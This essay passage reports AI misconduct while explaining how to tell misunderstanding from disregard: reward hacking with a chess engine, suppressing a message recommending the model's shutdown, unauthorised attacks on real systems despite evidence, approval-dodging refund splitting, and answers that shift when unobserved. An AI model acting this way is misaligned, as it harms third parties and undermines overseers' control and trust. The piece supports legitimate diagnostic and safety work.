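A misunderstanding about priorities best explains Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour in the maths set-up. It may not explain the other models' behaviour, and it fits poorly where a model interfered in 97% of trials after being explicitly told not to. The behaviour may have several causes across the thirteen models.

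### How much a better wording proves

A chess experiment from November 2026 is a simpler case of the same problem. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier test in which GPT-6 Astra had to play a strong chess program. The prompt described the game as a measure of "your ability" and gave credit only for a win. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

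Hoang argued that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. A new version of the instructions replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning" but did not ban engines or other tools. Astra used the engine in only 1 of 10 games. It won that game and lost the other nine.

Hoang had tried 41 wordings, three times each, before picking five for a longer test. A search like this can select wordings that did well by chance. If all 41 wordings had left engine use at 50%, each would have had a one in eight chance of showing none in three games, so about five would have looked perfect. Hoang guarded against this by running ten new games for each of the five. Ten games is still a small sample, and one use in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as about 45%. But that is far below 20 out of 20, so the wording clearly mattered.

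In a comment, Brendan Long replied that this doesn't make the model safe to use. An experimenter can try every phrasing and see which one works, but a user has to know beforehand. The support manager would have to think of the phrase "the total owed to a customer" before the assistant split its first refund.

Long's reply concerns safety, while Hoang's result concerns diagnosis. The result is some evidence there, but weaker than it may seem, because a clearer instruction can also change the behaviour of a model that understood all along. Such a model may exploit a loophole as long as the wording can be read as allowing it, and stop once it can't.

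Suppose engineers expect a clearer instruction to stop the behaviour 90% of the time if the cause was misunderstanding, and 40% of the time if it was disregard. If the behaviour stops, the odds of misunderstanding rise by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. If it continues, the odds of disregard rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1, or 6. On these assumptions, a failed clarification is much stronger evidence than a successful one, so o3's persistence after METR told it not to cheat is stronger evidence of disregard than Astra's improvement is of misunderstanding.

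Astra's silence about the engine is also ambiguous. Astra may have kept quiet because it knew it was breaking the rules, or because it considered the engine a normal tool and saw no reason to mention it. Asking a fresh copy of Astra whether the original wording allows another player to use an engine would help distinguish these explanations.

### Strategic and other influences in 23 models

Single cases can't show whether bad actions generally depend on what a model stands to gain. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, looked for a broader pattern by testing 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces and collecting more than 600,000 samples. In each workplace, the model could do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI system.

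The researchers varied twelve features of the situation independently. Six were strategic, meaning they affected whether the bad action would serve some goal. These included whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether somebody planned to replace the model, and whether a person would review its actions. The six non-strategic features included instructions about independence, explicit warnings against misbehaviour, the date, and the amount of irrelevant text.

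They then estimated how much each feature multiplied the odds of a bad action:

odds = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂)

*b* sets the starting level for a given model and workplace, and each *c* is the contribution of one feature. A feature with *c* = 0.69 doubles the odds, because e^0.69 is about 2. That raises a rate of 5% to about 9.5%, and 50% to about 67%. Effects on the odds can be compared between rare and common behaviours, whereas a rise of four percentage points means much more for a rare behaviour.

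Strategic and non-strategic features predicted the behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from two strategic features (a stated goal and a conflict with people's goals) and two kinds of instruction (warnings against acting in ways people would disapprove of and instructions about independence). The effect of human review wasn't among the largest.

A conflict of goals shouldn't have mattered so much if these models had simply misread their tasks, and the non-strategic features should have mattered much less if the models had only been calculating what served their goals. Both mattered equally, which counts against any single explanation for all the behaviour.

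It doesn't mean that half the bad actions came from disregarding instructions. A stated goal can lead a model to misjudge what the user cares about most, which would be a misunderstanding with a strategic cause. A warning against misbehaviour might also restrain a model that already knew what people wanted. Järviniemi and colleagues avoid calling the behaviour "misaligned" because the word suggests that the model's values differ from people's, and their data often fit other explanations.

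They found no sign that strategic features as a group matter more or less in more capable models. They found some evidence that more capable models respond more strongly to a conflict of goals, though with a lot of variation. *Model Incrimination* did find that reward hacking was strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones, though its set of cases was much smaller.

Järviniemi and colleagues also warn of an error that could spoil many investigations. Bad actions were so rare at first that the researchers had to adjust the scenarios to produce any. If a scenario contains a threat to the model and is adjusted until the model misbehaves, removing the threat will probably lower the rate of misbehavior even if the threat was irrelevant, because the adjustments only suited the original version. To reduce this problem, the researchers tried their adjustments on random combinations of features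 and on randomly chosen models.

The support engineers could make the same mistake if they rewrote the £270 ticket until the assistant reliably split the refund, then tested each possible cause by removing it from that one version. They should confirm any cause they find by testing it on other large-refund tickets that they haven't rewritten.

### When a model explains the evidence away

Some incidents are hard to classify as either misunderstanding or disregard, because the system had good evidence that it was doing harm but reasoned that evidence away. During cybersecurity exercises that an outside company had built, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic first reported that the models appeared to have attacked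 real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. After a longer investigation, it revised this account and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the information it had received, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

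The investigators then restarted the model from two points in the record, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. At the point where it was about to commit to its harmful plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs with this evidence, compared with about 11% without it. It went ahead in about 45% of runs in both cases. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet made it abandon its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

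In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This looks more like a misunderstanding about permission, though a careless one, since the model almost never questioned its assumption.

Anthropic calls the problem in Mythos 5 biased reasoning and says it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of its own dishonesty. Lawyers have a related concept, wilful blindness, for people who avoid learning what they could easily find out. For an engineer choosing a remedy, how the model responds to new evidence matters more than what the problem is called. Better information changed what Mythos 5 wrote but left its actions mostly the same, so the developer has to guard against this problem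 as it would against disregard of instructions.

The investigation also found two effects that could mislead anyone who repeats these tests. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems the exercise covered made it stop immediately in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier, so the same instruction can seem to work or fail depending on its position. When Anthropic asked the model whether it might be doing real harm, it admitted this possibility in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when Anthropic promised that the operators wouldn't read the reply.

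Each of Anthropic's restarts began with a record of what the model had already done, so some of the later misbehaviour may have continued the earlier pattern. Rerunning the whole task from the beginning avoids this problem, but the model may then never reach the situation in question.

### Acting on mixed evidence

Suppose the support company's tests give conflicting results. A clearer limit stops nearly all the splitting, which favours misunderstanding. But under the old wording, the assistant splits refunds less often when approval is quick, and a fresh copy answers that another assistant shouldn't split refunds. The original assistant lists every payment openly in the daily summary.

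The engineers can conclude that the wait for approval was one cause of the splitting under the old wording, and that the assistant could tell splitting was wrong when asked. They have found no sign of concealment. They can't conclude that the assistant would obey other limits, or that another model would have acted for the same reason.

If the assistant recognised that it was being tested, that could explain both its openness in the summary and its obedience to the clearer limit. The engineers might therefore also look at evidence from outside the tests, such as last month's live refunds. If the assistant split refunds more often on days when approvals were slow, it did so when no experimenter was involved.

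A negative result should count for less than a positive one. When a prediction fails, the usual reason may be that the test was badly designed, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends changing one's mind very little unless the test would clearly have detected the behaviour. The engineers can check this by telling a copy of the assistant to hide its split refunds and seeing whether the summary test catches it. If it doesn't, the real assistant's honest-looking summaries are only weak evidence that it is honest.

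The company can act before settling the question. Suppose the engineers put the chance of disregard at 30%, and expect that if the assistant is disregarding the instruction, relying on a clearer sentence alone would cost £5,000 in improper refunds. Software that adds up each customer's refunds costs £500 and works whatever the assistant's motive. The expected loss without it is 0.3 × £5,000, or £1,500, so the company should buy it. The software would be worth buying if the chance of disregard were anything above 10%.

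Whether to take more expensive measures, such as retraining or withdrawing the assistant, depends more on the diagnosis. To inform that decision, the company should keep records of each incident and test the same explanations on the next one. If the assistant looks for ways around the new software, that will be much stronger evidence of disregard than anything in the first £270.
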